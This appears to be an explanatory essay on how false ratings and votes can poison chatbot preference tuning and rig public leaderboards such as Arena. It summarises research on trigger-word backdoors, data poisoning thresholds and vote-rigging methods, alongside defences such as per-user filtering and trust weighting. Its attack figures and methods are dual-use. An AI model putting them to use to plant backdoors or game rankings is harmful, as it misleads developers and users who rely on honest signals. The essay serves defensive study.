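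There is also evidence that flattery mostly arises before preference tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage. Before preference tuning, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. The tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned from fixed datasets, so the result is weak evidence about a company that adds its own users' thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did. It is consistent with a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which states that preference tuning increases flattery when flattering replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. Sincere presses can therefore make a model more flattering or leave it much as it was, depending on who presses and what the model already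 tends to write.

### A thousand people who disagree

Suppose 10,000 people rate a chatbot's answer about a religious custom. The 9,000 who don't follow the religion find the answer clear and approve it, while the 1,000 who do follow it find the answer insulting and punish it. None of them is a vandal, because every press reports what the person thinks. The 1,000 still wouldn't be vandals if a community leader had asked them all to look at the answer, as long as they read it and pressed honestly. They would be vandals if they had punished the answer unread to make a point, or if they were really ten people using a hundred accounts each. In all these cases the developer could see the same thousand punishing presses on one subject within a day or so.

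Filtering out the thousand would gain very little. With their presses included, q is 10% and the system moves towards the majority's answer at 80% of full speed, so removing them would only get it there slightly sooner. But the approval rate would rise from 90% to 100%, and the developer would lose the only evidence that the answer offends the people it describes. If the filter discarded all of these accounts' ratings, the developer would also lose their ratings on other questions, including some that the thousand know more about than anyone else.

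*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) distinguishes unavoidable random variation between raters from systematic disagreement, which on subjects such as hate speech can come from their values. Majority voting hides both. If a developer collects five ratings per item from a crowd in which 20% belong to a minority, the minority will outnumber the others on only about 6% of items. On a question that divides the two groups, the vote will nearly always give the majority's view.

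Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated such a crowd with 150 raters and 500 items. The more often the two groups disagreed, the worse the standard methods were at recovering the minority's view. Reliability scores from MACE, one of those methods, correlated at only 0.58 with the raters' true reliability. Ivey and colleagues' own method, which uses each rater's group, reached 0.81. Knowing the group helps to show that a disagreement is shared, but not that it is sincere, because an organised ring of vandals also disagrees consistently with everyone else.

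Fleisig and colleagues found the same weakness with real raters. They tested three common methods that rank people by reliability and remove the lowest. These methods often removed people who disagreed and kept the bad raters. On the survey data, none classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. The researchers advise removing fewer than 5% of raters, because removing more moved the average answer away from that of the genuine raters. Even with a 5% limit, a filter could remove half of the thousand if it ranked them lowest.

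Cobot's designers largely avoided this choice by giving each user a separate policy. A chatbot can similarly adapt its tone or humour to each user, but a developer who must set one rule for everybody, such as what counts as hate speech, has to decide whose objections matter. The presses alone can't settle that, so the developer would have to ask some of the thousand what was wrong with the answer, much as Wikipedia's editors are supposed to speak to a newcomer before blocking them.

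## How few false ratings can change a model or a ranking?

Suppose a chatbot's users press its buttons a million times between two rounds of training, and a vandal adds 200 false presses, or 0.02% of the total. The vandal can aim all 200 at one subject, such as the safety record of a small company. If honest users pressed only 50 times on that subject, the vandal has supplied 80% of the feedback the system receives on it.

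### Large numbers protect popular subjects

With h honest presses on a subject and k false ones, the vandal's share of the presses on that subject is

q = k / (h + k).

Presses on other subjects don't appear in the formula. The two-reply system described earlier learns at 1 − 2q times its full speed, and a negative speed means it moves towards the false answer. The results for a vandal with 200 presses are as follows.

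| Honest presses on the subject | Vandal's share | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | −60% |
| 200 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 9% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 98% |

A reward model goes wrong in the same way. If it learned from 50 honest choices and 200 false ones, it would predict that people prefer the true answer only 20% of the time, and the language model would then train on that prediction.

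The formula treats each subject as separate, but in a real model, ratings on one subject also affect others. Honest ratings on similar subjects therefore give an obscure subject some protection, though only experiments can show how much.

### What one user can teach a model

Hillel and colleagues tried to make a language model treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. In the easiest case for the attacker, he or she can write records straight into the training file. Of the file's 2,000 records, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers used the KTO method to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on this file. The tuned model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general ability only fell from 63.2% to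 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

An ordinary user can't write the model's replies, but can use the coin-flip prompts described earlier to try to get the false claim. GPT-5 produced it in 43% of trials, and the two 7-billion-parameter models in the study did so in 47% and 68%. After Zephyr was tuned on the resulting feedback, again with 10% of the records poisoned, it chose the false claim in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. A version of the attack aimed more directly at the test question raised this to 65%.

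Answers to open questions were much harder to influence. When files had 1,000 to 5,000 records, with up to 40% poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about wags. The false claim reached 16% of open answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the practical danger from invented facts is much smaller than you would expect from the 65% figure.

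Attackers can teach a model bad habits more easily than invented facts. When the attacker approved code with a particular security flaw, the tuned model wrote that flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, though only 200 of the 2,000 records were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so the tuning only had to make it do so more often. A programming chatbot may therefore be a better target than one that answers questions about animals.

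The tuning method also mattered. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with at least 51% under KTO. It gave the claim in 5% of open answers. DPO's effect was clearly weaker on multiple-choice questions, although the researchers call its overall effect comparable to KTO's.

Ten percent of the whole file is a huge share for one user. If honest users press a million times, a vandal would need about 111,000 false presses to reach it. But the ordinary feedback presumably contained nothing about wags, so the attacker supplied all the feedback on that subject. The experiment resembles the top row of the table above, and it doesn't show what would happen if honest users had rated the same question.

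Hillel and colleagues partly answer the objection with a test on false financial news. The original model's answers matched the false headlines in 34% of multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones (about 1%), that share rose to 73%. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records, because ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to cancel their effect.

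### Does the number matter more than the share?

The best-known evidence for this view comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger phrase, by adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained the trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

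The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the number needed stays roughly constant, a bigger dataset is no safer, and it gives an attacker more places to hide the documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example prompts and replies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

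In that experiment, Souly and colleagues always included as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The clean data they increased a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. This unrelated data did not dilute the attack, which fits with counting the examples on each subject separately. The result doesn't show that an attack would survive a hundred times as many honest examples on the same subject.

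They also didn't test ratings or preference tuning. A poisoned document contains the exact text the attacker wants the model to learn, while a button press only rewards or penalizes text the model has already written. The financial-news test suggests the finding also holds for ratings when nobody else rates the subject, but this was a single test of a small model on multiple-choice questions.

The number of false ratings needed greatly affects how hard an attack is to carry out. One person could make 200 presses in an afternoon, but supplying 5% of the ratings in a file with a million honest ones would take more than 52,000 presses and probably many fake accounts.

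### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned chatbot

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest rater who wants a chatbot to obey any harmful request containing a secret trigger word. The rater writes harmful requests, adds the trigger word, and picks the more harmful of two replies. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had chosen the less harmful reply.

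The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test pairs. When 0.5% of the training comparisons (212 conversations) were poisoned, it did so in only 43% of pairs that contained the trigger, and at 5% poisoning, in only 28%. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

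The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it on the reward model's scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in chatbots with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded with 3% of the comparisons poisoned, but its effect mostly stayed within that topic.

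The gap may exist because the chatbot writes its own replies during reinforcement learning, and the reward model can only reward a harmful reply that the chatbot has produced. The attacker chose some of the prompts but couldn't choose the replies.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran the reinforcement learning twice, the chatbot was trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times. The backdoor was still weaker than after a single run at 5%, where the chatbot was trained on them roughly 2,130 times. This is only modest evidence, because repeating a prompt is not the same as using two different ones. They also never held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while enlarging the dataset, which is the test that Souly and colleagues ran.

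The two findings may differ because of what the honest raters were rating. Every honest comparison in Rando and Tramèr's data concerned harmlessness, so the honest raters and the attacker gave opposing ratings on the same subject. In the wag experiment, the honest feedback was about other things. If this explanation is right, an attacker needs a large share of the ratings on a subject that honest raters also rate, but only a modest number of presses on one they don't. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the share and the number of false ratings on one subject.

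In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker with a commercial or political motive who wants a chatbot to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a favourable or unfavourable light. They added 3,500 complete poisoned comparisons (1%) to a public dataset of 349,000 derived from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (nearly 5%) to another public dataset of 44,000.

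The researchers then trained a chatbot in rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the chatbot was trained on those picks. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that at least 10% of the top-ranked replies mentioned the target in the intended way. In 10 of the 12 cases that aimed for favourable mentions, the target appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked replies, often where it had nothing to do with the question, so users would notice. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in 3% or less of the top-ranked replies.

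These results overstate what a button press can do, because the attacker wrote the replies as well as rating them. The chatbot also trained on the attacker's preferred replies as examples before any reinforcement learning. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean chatbot already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its replies. A malicious rater with a thumbs button is in a similar position, and could more easily strengthen an existing tendency than introduce a new one.

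They also found a simple defence. When choosing among the poisoned chatbot's replies, a clean reward model seldom picked the ones that mentioned the target, unless most of the replies did. They therefore recommend taking the reward model's data and the chatbot's examples from separate sources, so that one batch of poisoned data can't corrupt both.

### What newer experiments add

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of stages on newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They planted a trigger phrase meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used the same harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, and 4,500 refusal examples for supervised fine-tuning.

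When the researchers poisoned only the refusals, later training on clean preferences reduced the attack's success to almost nothing. When they poisoned only the preferences, the result depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from comparisons without a reward model, reversing 2% of the comparisons (about 850) was enough to make the trigger work every time on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With a reward model and PPO, reversing even 5% had no significant effect.

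But poisoning both stages made the attack succeed under PPO too, with 2% of the refusals (90 examples) poisoned. Under DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and no more than 1% of the comparisons brought the success rate close to 100%. A developer who tested each stage separately would therefore have underestimated the danger, which could come from two attackers who don't know each other.

Sanderson and colleagues could not get a working backdoor by poisoning only the reward model's training data, at a rate of 5%, which casts some doubt on the 5% figure from 2023. Rando and Tramèr's chatbots had also learned from the poisoned data during supervised fine-tuning, though Rando and Tramèr state that the attack works without this. The difference in results could also come from the models or the details of training.

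A reversed comparison does more damage than an added one, because it removes an honest choice as well as supplying a false one. In the two-reply system, an honest choice of A adds 0.5 × (1 − p) to t, and a false choice of B subtracts 0.5 × p. Replacing one with the other lowers t by 0.5, whatever the value of p. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses a more general version of this fact to limit the damage from a fixed number of reversals. Ordinary users can't reverse other people's ratings, but a rater whom a company has asked to judge a particular comparison can reverse it by picking the worse reply.

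A model that learns a false preference almost perfectly may still rarely act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers tuned two models by DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons favoured replies hostile to AI. Tuning raised the share of those comparisons in which the model preferred the hostile reply from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other. But the models showed only limited hostility to AI in their answers to new prompts.

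One likely reason is that DPO rewards a change in relative probability. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a false reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand and leaves the probability of the true reply unchanged. The false reply is then a hundred times as likely, which satisfies the training rule, but a user would still almost never see it. The same effect may help explain why the wag attack worked much better on multiple-choice questions, where the model chooses between two given answers.

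The experiments on ratings all used fairly small open models, and none included a company's other reward signals or its checks on feedback. They show that a few hundred false ratings can be enough to change a model under favourable conditions, but they don't give a threshold for a commercial chatbot. A developer who relied on a figure such as 5% would be taking a risk, since changing the method or poisoning a second stage lowered it.

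### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Votes can also shape AI systems through public rankings. The most prominent is Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened to the public as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes.

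As described earlier, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. The site chooses the pair at random and reveals the names after the vote. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of j − score of i) / 400)).

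A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the time, and a model 10 points ahead should win 51.4%.

A ranking is easy to disturb when scores are close. If two models have 10,000 votes between them and a gap of 10 points, the leader has about 5,144 wins and the other has 4,856. An attacker could reverse their order with 289 false votes for the second model, less than 3% of the total. If the gap were 100 points, the leader would have about 6,400 wins, and the attacker would need about 2,800 false votes.

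In an extreme case, researchers at MIT and IBM displaced a model from first place by removing 0.003% of the ratings, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. A malicious rater can't delete other people's votes and could hardly know in advance which ones mattered most, so the finding mainly shows that the leading model's margin can be tiny. Arena publishes the uncertainty in its scores and marks the resulting ties, but a company advertising its first place has little reason to mention them.

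### A thousand votes, or a few hundred

Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, tested how well this works. The researchers collected replies from 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise each model by its choice of words. With well-chosen prompts, the program identified the target model with more than 95% accuracy. This is easier than recognising a human author, because the attacker chooses the prompt and can collect sample replies beforehand.

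The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker submitted prompts, voted for the target when the program recognised it, and otherwise abstained.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
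| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack takes far more prompts than votes because a given model appears in only about one pair in 65. This makes it more conspicuous than the vote counts suggest. In the table, too, a model with fewer genuine votes was easier to move. The last-place model had 2,443 genuine votes, compared with 47,703 for the fifth-place model, and rose four places with about an eighth as many false votes.

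*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the other 64 pairs. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote on two other models can change the target's score. If the target has often beaten model X, false votes for X make those wins count for more and raise the target's score. The attacker can also lower the score of the model ranked just above the target.

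The test covered 129 models and again used about 1.7 million real votes. After 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared had raised it by four places on average, while one who used every pair had raised it by about ten. Using every pair still raised the target by five or six places when it appeared in none of the new pairs. Another 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by no more than one place.

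Min and colleagues write that rigging "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank, but their main comparisons use 20,000. The confusion arises partly because the two teams count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every pair on which the attacker could vote, while the Google-led team counts only the pairs in which the attacker recognised the target. Among 20,000 random pairs of 129 models, about 310 would include any particular model. Min and colleagues' gain of four places therefore took about 310 votes on the target, close to the 381 in the last row of the table, so the two simulations broadly agree. Small moves can take a few hundred votes, and a climb from fifth to first takes a few thousand.

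Most of these results assume that the attacker knows which models are replying. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the attacker had to recognise them from their replies. The average gain was five places for an attacker who had the site's past votes and three for one who had only the public scores. Min and colleagues also tried their program on replies from the real site, without casting false votes. For each of three models, it was right in 22 to 30 of 30 cases.

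### Arena's defences

The Google-led team warned Arena in August 2024 and helped it to plan defences. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. To compare defences, the team estimated what an attack would cost:

cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × price per action + cost of the recognition program.

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions (prompts or votes) are almost free, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition program. Requiring a login raises the price of each account, limiting the votes per account means the attacker needs more accounts, and tests that distinguish people from bots raise the price of each action.

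The strongest measure listed was to ignore or discount any prompt that someone had used before. An attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt each time and train the program to recognise replies to it, at about $2.20 per prompt. Moving a model from second to first would take 45,000 prompts and cost about $99,000. That is a serious obstacle for a vandal, but not for a company that expects to profit from first place. A company promoting its own model might also pay less, because it could build a recognisable pattern into the model's replies.

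Before the warning, Arena already had bot protection, voting limits and a check for suspicious users. LMArena's policy (2025), last updated in May of that year, also lists an automated bot test for every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and the removal of duplicates among the most frequent prompts. The site delays publishing its ranking so that staff can deal with problems by hand. At that point, optional logins and further statistical checks were still only planned.

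These measures make a crude attack much harder, but it is hard to know how well they stop a careful one, because nobody outside Arena can test them at scale without corrupting the real ranking. In Min and colleagues' simulations, discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced the best attacks' gain from about ten places to six or seven. Such a filter also discards honest votes for an underdog.

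LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce and audit it. The same records also help attackers, as the gap between five places and three in the realistic test suggests. The Google-led team had considered nearly the opposite approach, in which the site would publish slightly altered scores. An attacker who copied the public ranking to look like a normal voter would then also copy the errors, which would reveal the attack. But everyone else would see a less accurate ranking too.

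New models are probably the weakest point. Under the 2025 policy, the site normally ranked a model after about 3,000 votes, and until then gave it five times the usual weight when choosing pairs. The extra weight lets honest voters judge a new model quickly, but it also shows the model to attackers more often. If 300 of the 3,000 votes were false, they would make up 10% of the total. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, that share moved three middling models by four to eleven places. The site's 82 million votes overall would offer a new model little direct protection.

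### Why a ranking acts as a reward

Votes on Arena can influence a model's training in several ways, most directly as data, though a vote doesn't change the model by itself. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena offered developers who wanted to improve their models the votes and conversations involving those models. For an unreleased model, it could share up to 20% of the votes. A developer that used these votes for preference tuning would be training on the choices of anonymous volunteers, including any false ones.

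Developers can also use the score to choose between versions of a model. They could test several unreleased versions on the site under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and release the one that did best. This resembles the repeated selection in the Coca-Cola experiment, except that a company does the selecting instead of the training program. False votes for one version could affect which model millions of people use, even if no one trained a model on those votes.

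A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to train for whatever Arena's voters like. LMArena told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. People also bet on which company will lead the ranking, so someone can profit from it without building a model.

The reward can distort development even if every vote is honest. Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete in the ranking, analysed 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Its researchers argued that private testing gave some developers an unfair advantage, and that models were becoming better suited to Arena than to general use. Testing many versions tends to raise a developer's best score even when the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest-scoring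 of ten identical versions will, on average, appear nearly 8 points better than it is.

Arena said in *Our response* that this bias disappears quickly, and promised to state clearly that every developer may test several versions. Its May 2025 policy added that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the chosen model's score would remain provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

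According to the software developer Simon Willison, the version of Llama 4 that did well on Arena's ranking was not the one Meta released to the public. Honest voters had rewarded a model that most people could not use. Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test it again.

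## How can a system find vandals or limit their influence?

A developer who suspects false ratings can look for the vandals and discard their ratings. The developer can also limit how much any one person's ratings count, which doesn't require knowing who is lying. Both approaches can also reduce the influence of honest people, especially newcomers and people with unusual views.

### Judging a rater's whole record

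A single rating is weak evidence about the person who gave it. Suppose a developer compares users' ratings with the judgements of a model that is right 80% of the time. An honest user will disagree with the model on 20% of messages, and a vandal who reverses every rating will disagree on 80%. If the developer discards every rating that differs from the model's judgement, this loses a fifth of the honest ratings and keeps a fifth of the false ones. The developer could instead wait until each user has rated ten messages, then remove anyone who disagrees with the model on six or more. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to one another, this removes about 97% of the vandals and only 0.6% of the honest users.

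Ju and colleagues tested this idea with the simulated users described earlier, giving each about ten messages whose correct labels were known. They then trained a small classifier on 200 messages that the users had labeled, sometimes falsely, and measured its errors on 1,000 other correctly labeled messages.

Their filters use cross-validation. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the developer can compare each user's label with the prediction of a model that never saw it. Three methods then use the user's whole record:

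- Per-user removal discards everything from a user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
- Per-user and per-example removal discards the worst users entirely, and then discards individual disputed labels from everyone else.
- Soft per-user robust removal (PURR) gives each label a score and discards those with low scores. The score is a × (the probability that the model gives to this label) + (1 − a) × (the average of that probability over the user's other labels), where the developer chooses a.

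For example, suppose a = 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.3. The score is 0.60 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.25 if they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would keep the label from the first user and discard the same label from the second.

The table gives the classifier's error rate when all users were honest and when half were vandals of one kind. Ordinary vandals reversed 80% of their labels. "Master trolls" also reversed 80%, but their messages were written to fool a classifier. "Gaslight trolls" sent only unsafe messages of this difficult kind and labelled them all safe.

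| Kind of vandal | Standard training | Removing single disputed labels | Per-user removal | Per-user and per-example removal | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest users only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Labels all safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Labels all unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
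| Lazy (random) | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

When all users were honest, the three per-user methods had error rates of 4% to 6%, so they did little harm. Against ordinary vandals, their error rates were 12% to 23%, compared with 31% for standard training. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figures and describes Meta's plan to filter the chatbot's public feedback with per-user methods before training on it.

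Removing users based only on their whole record led to an error rate of 23%, compared with 19% for removing disputed labels one at a time. Ordinary vandals label a fifth of their messages correctly, and removing a user discards those labels too. Combining users' records with evidence about individual labels worked best.

Even the combined method wasted a lot of data. Against ordinary vandals, only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. As with the earlier filters, honest people with unusual views would be the most likely to lose their ratings. Newcomers are also at risk, since someone with one rating has no record to outweigh a chance disagreement.

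Ju and colleagues also tried soft PURR on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. It identified poor messages better than a method that judged each message separately, which supports the idea that people who behave badly do so repeatedly. But the messages had no ratings, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find false presses. Users who gave BlenderBot 3 a thumbs-down could also choose a reason from a menu, such as "off topic" or "rude". A developer could check the reason against the reply, though a vandal can choose a plausible one.

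### Vandals whose records look good

Every per-user method did worse than standard training against the gaslight vandals. Ju and colleagues suggest this is because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult unsafe messages. Such data gives a model little evidence that the false labels are wrong. The same problem arises when a vandal supplies all the ratings on an obscure subject.

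This explanation seems incomplete, though. Per-user removal removed 63% of the gaslight examples and nothing else, yet the classifier's error rate rose from 21% with no filter to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why removing so many false labels made the classifier worse.

A vandal can also earn a good record deliberately. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites an old result from economics, that people who deal with each other repeatedly may profit from building a false reputation. Someone could rate a hundred recipes honestly and then lie about one company's safety record. The simulated vandals each lied at a constant rate, so none of them used this strategy. A developer could keep a separate record for each topic, but then most people's records would be too short to judge.

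### When consistent vandals are useful

A rater who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, if the developer knows which is which. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) uses this fact to recover correct labels even when most raters are vandals.

The method borrows from the grading of school essays, where several graders read each essay and some are stricter than others. Five users from a pool of 50 label each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical technique, then sorts the messages into two clusters and estimates how often each user labels the messages in each cluster as safe. If Ann and Bob nearly always agree and Cal nearly always contradicts them, the clusters are easy to find. But the labels alone can't show whether Ann or Cal is the vandal, so Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe and treats the larger cluster as the safe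 one.

In simulations, either half or 90% of the users were vandals. "Diligent" vandals reversed either 80% or 95% of their labels, while "lazy" ones chose the same proportions at random. When 90% of the users were vandals who reversed 95% of their labels, the method still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When the same share answered at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote, because random labels gave it no pattern to reverse.

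Ilagan argues that a coordinated majority would defeat the filters of Ju and colleagues, because the cross-validation model would learn the majority's false labels and its predictions would contradict the honest ones. This is plausible but untested. Ilagan lacked the computing power to run those filters, and compared latent class analysis only with majority voting.

Latent class analysis could also fail against more careful vandals. It gives each user fixed error rates, so it would misjudge people who are honest on most subjects and lie on one. And if users supply the messages, vandals could submit so many unsafe ones that the unsafe messages form the larger cluster, which would reverse every label.

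The method also requires a lot of work from honest users. Each user in the experiment labelled about 20 messages, which Ilagan says is five times as many as the cross-validation method would need. With a real chatbot, some of those messages would come from other people's private conversations. The analysis can't use labels from someone who has given only one kind, so it would ignore a newcomer who had only pressed approve.

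### Counting each person once

Suppose 60 users each approve a reply once and one vandal punishes it 100 times. Whether the reply is rewarded or punished overall depends on how the system adds up the presses.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add all presses | 60 − 100 | −40 |
| Count each user once and take the average | (60 − 1) / 61 | +0.97 |
| The same rule, after the vandal opens 100 accounts | (60 − 100) / 160 | −0.25 |

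Counting each user once almost eliminates the vandal's influence, and it treats a newcomer's press like anyone else's. Cobot's separate policies had a similar effect. Heavy contributors lose influence, whether or not they are honest.

On Community Notes, the most active raters have considerable influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the system's published code without the ratings of the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes that had been displayed publicly, 4,587 (3%) lost that status. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each rater's activity counts. They don't show that the ten were dishonest, and a limit would also discard useful work in a system that already has too few ratings.

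The last row of the table shows the main problem with any limit of this kind. If the vandal makes each of the 100 presses from a different account, they all count in full again, so the limit only makes the vandal switch to fake accounts.

### Making accounts harder to get

*It Takes Two* (2024), a paper on checking work in blockchain networks, points out that no voting system can stop fake accounts if the attacker has unlimited resources. A developer can only make each account more expensive. For example, if each account required a usable phone number that cost $2, the 100 accounts in the table would cost a vandal $200. Arena's login and bot checks also make fake accounts more expensive.

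Community Notes requires a verified phone number, an account at least six months old, and no recent violations of X's rules. In a conversation published by TED (2026), Jay Baxter, one of the system's builders, added that the number must come from a trusted carrier. The waiting period stops a vandal from opening accounts during a dispute and using them the same day. But it excludes honest newcomers for six months, and the phone rule excludes anyone who can't get an accepted number or is afraid to link one to their account.

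Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, trusts people with an email address from an organisation that doesn't give addresses to just anyone. It doesn't ask for a phone number. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) gives the World Health Organization's domain as an acceptable example and the public service Proton Mail as an unacceptable one. This rule favours people who work for established institutions, so Tournesol also accepts people whom other users vouch for. Vouching means stating that an account belongs to a human who has no other account on the site (*Tournesol*, 2021).

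If vouching were unlimited, one dishonest member could vouch for a thousand fake accounts. On Tournesol, a user who vouches for m people gives each of them

0.8 × (the user's own trust) / (5 + m).

A fully trusted user has a trust of 1. If this user vouches for one person, that person receives 0.13. If the user vouches for 100 fake accounts, they receive 0.76 in total, or less than 0.01 each. The fake accounts could then vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches cannot add more than four times that user's own trust to the system.

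Tournesol still gives people without trust a small vote. For each video, it limits their total extra weight to 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated the video. Tournesol combines ratings in a more complicated way, but a simple weighted average of the earlier example illustrates the effect. If the 60 approving users are fully trusted, the 100 fake accounts share a weight of 8, and the average is (60 − 8) / 68, or +0.76. If the 60 are newcomers without trust, all 160 accounts count equally and the average is −0.25 again.

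Fake accounts can also leave honest newcomers with little influence. If ten newcomers rate a video on Tournesol alongside 60 trusted users, each newcomer's rating has a weight of 0.8. If 100 fake accounts rate it too, that weight falls to 0.07. Tournesol also halves the weight of ratings that users keep private, because outsiders can't check them. This reduces the influence of people who fear retaliation, such as someone rating a video that criticises their employer or government.

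### Averages that resist extreme ratings

A developer can also choose an aggregation rule that a few false ratings can't move far. The best-known is the median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted. If ratings are either +1 or −1, the median is whichever rating is more common. With 60 honest approvals and 40 fake punishments, the average falls to +0.20 while the median stays at +1. But with 100 fake punishments, the median drops to −1, which is worse than the average of −0.25.

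Using the median removes the influence of honest minorities as completely as that of vandals. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 people were insulted by an answer about a religious custom. Their presses lower the average from +1 to +0.80 but do not change the median.

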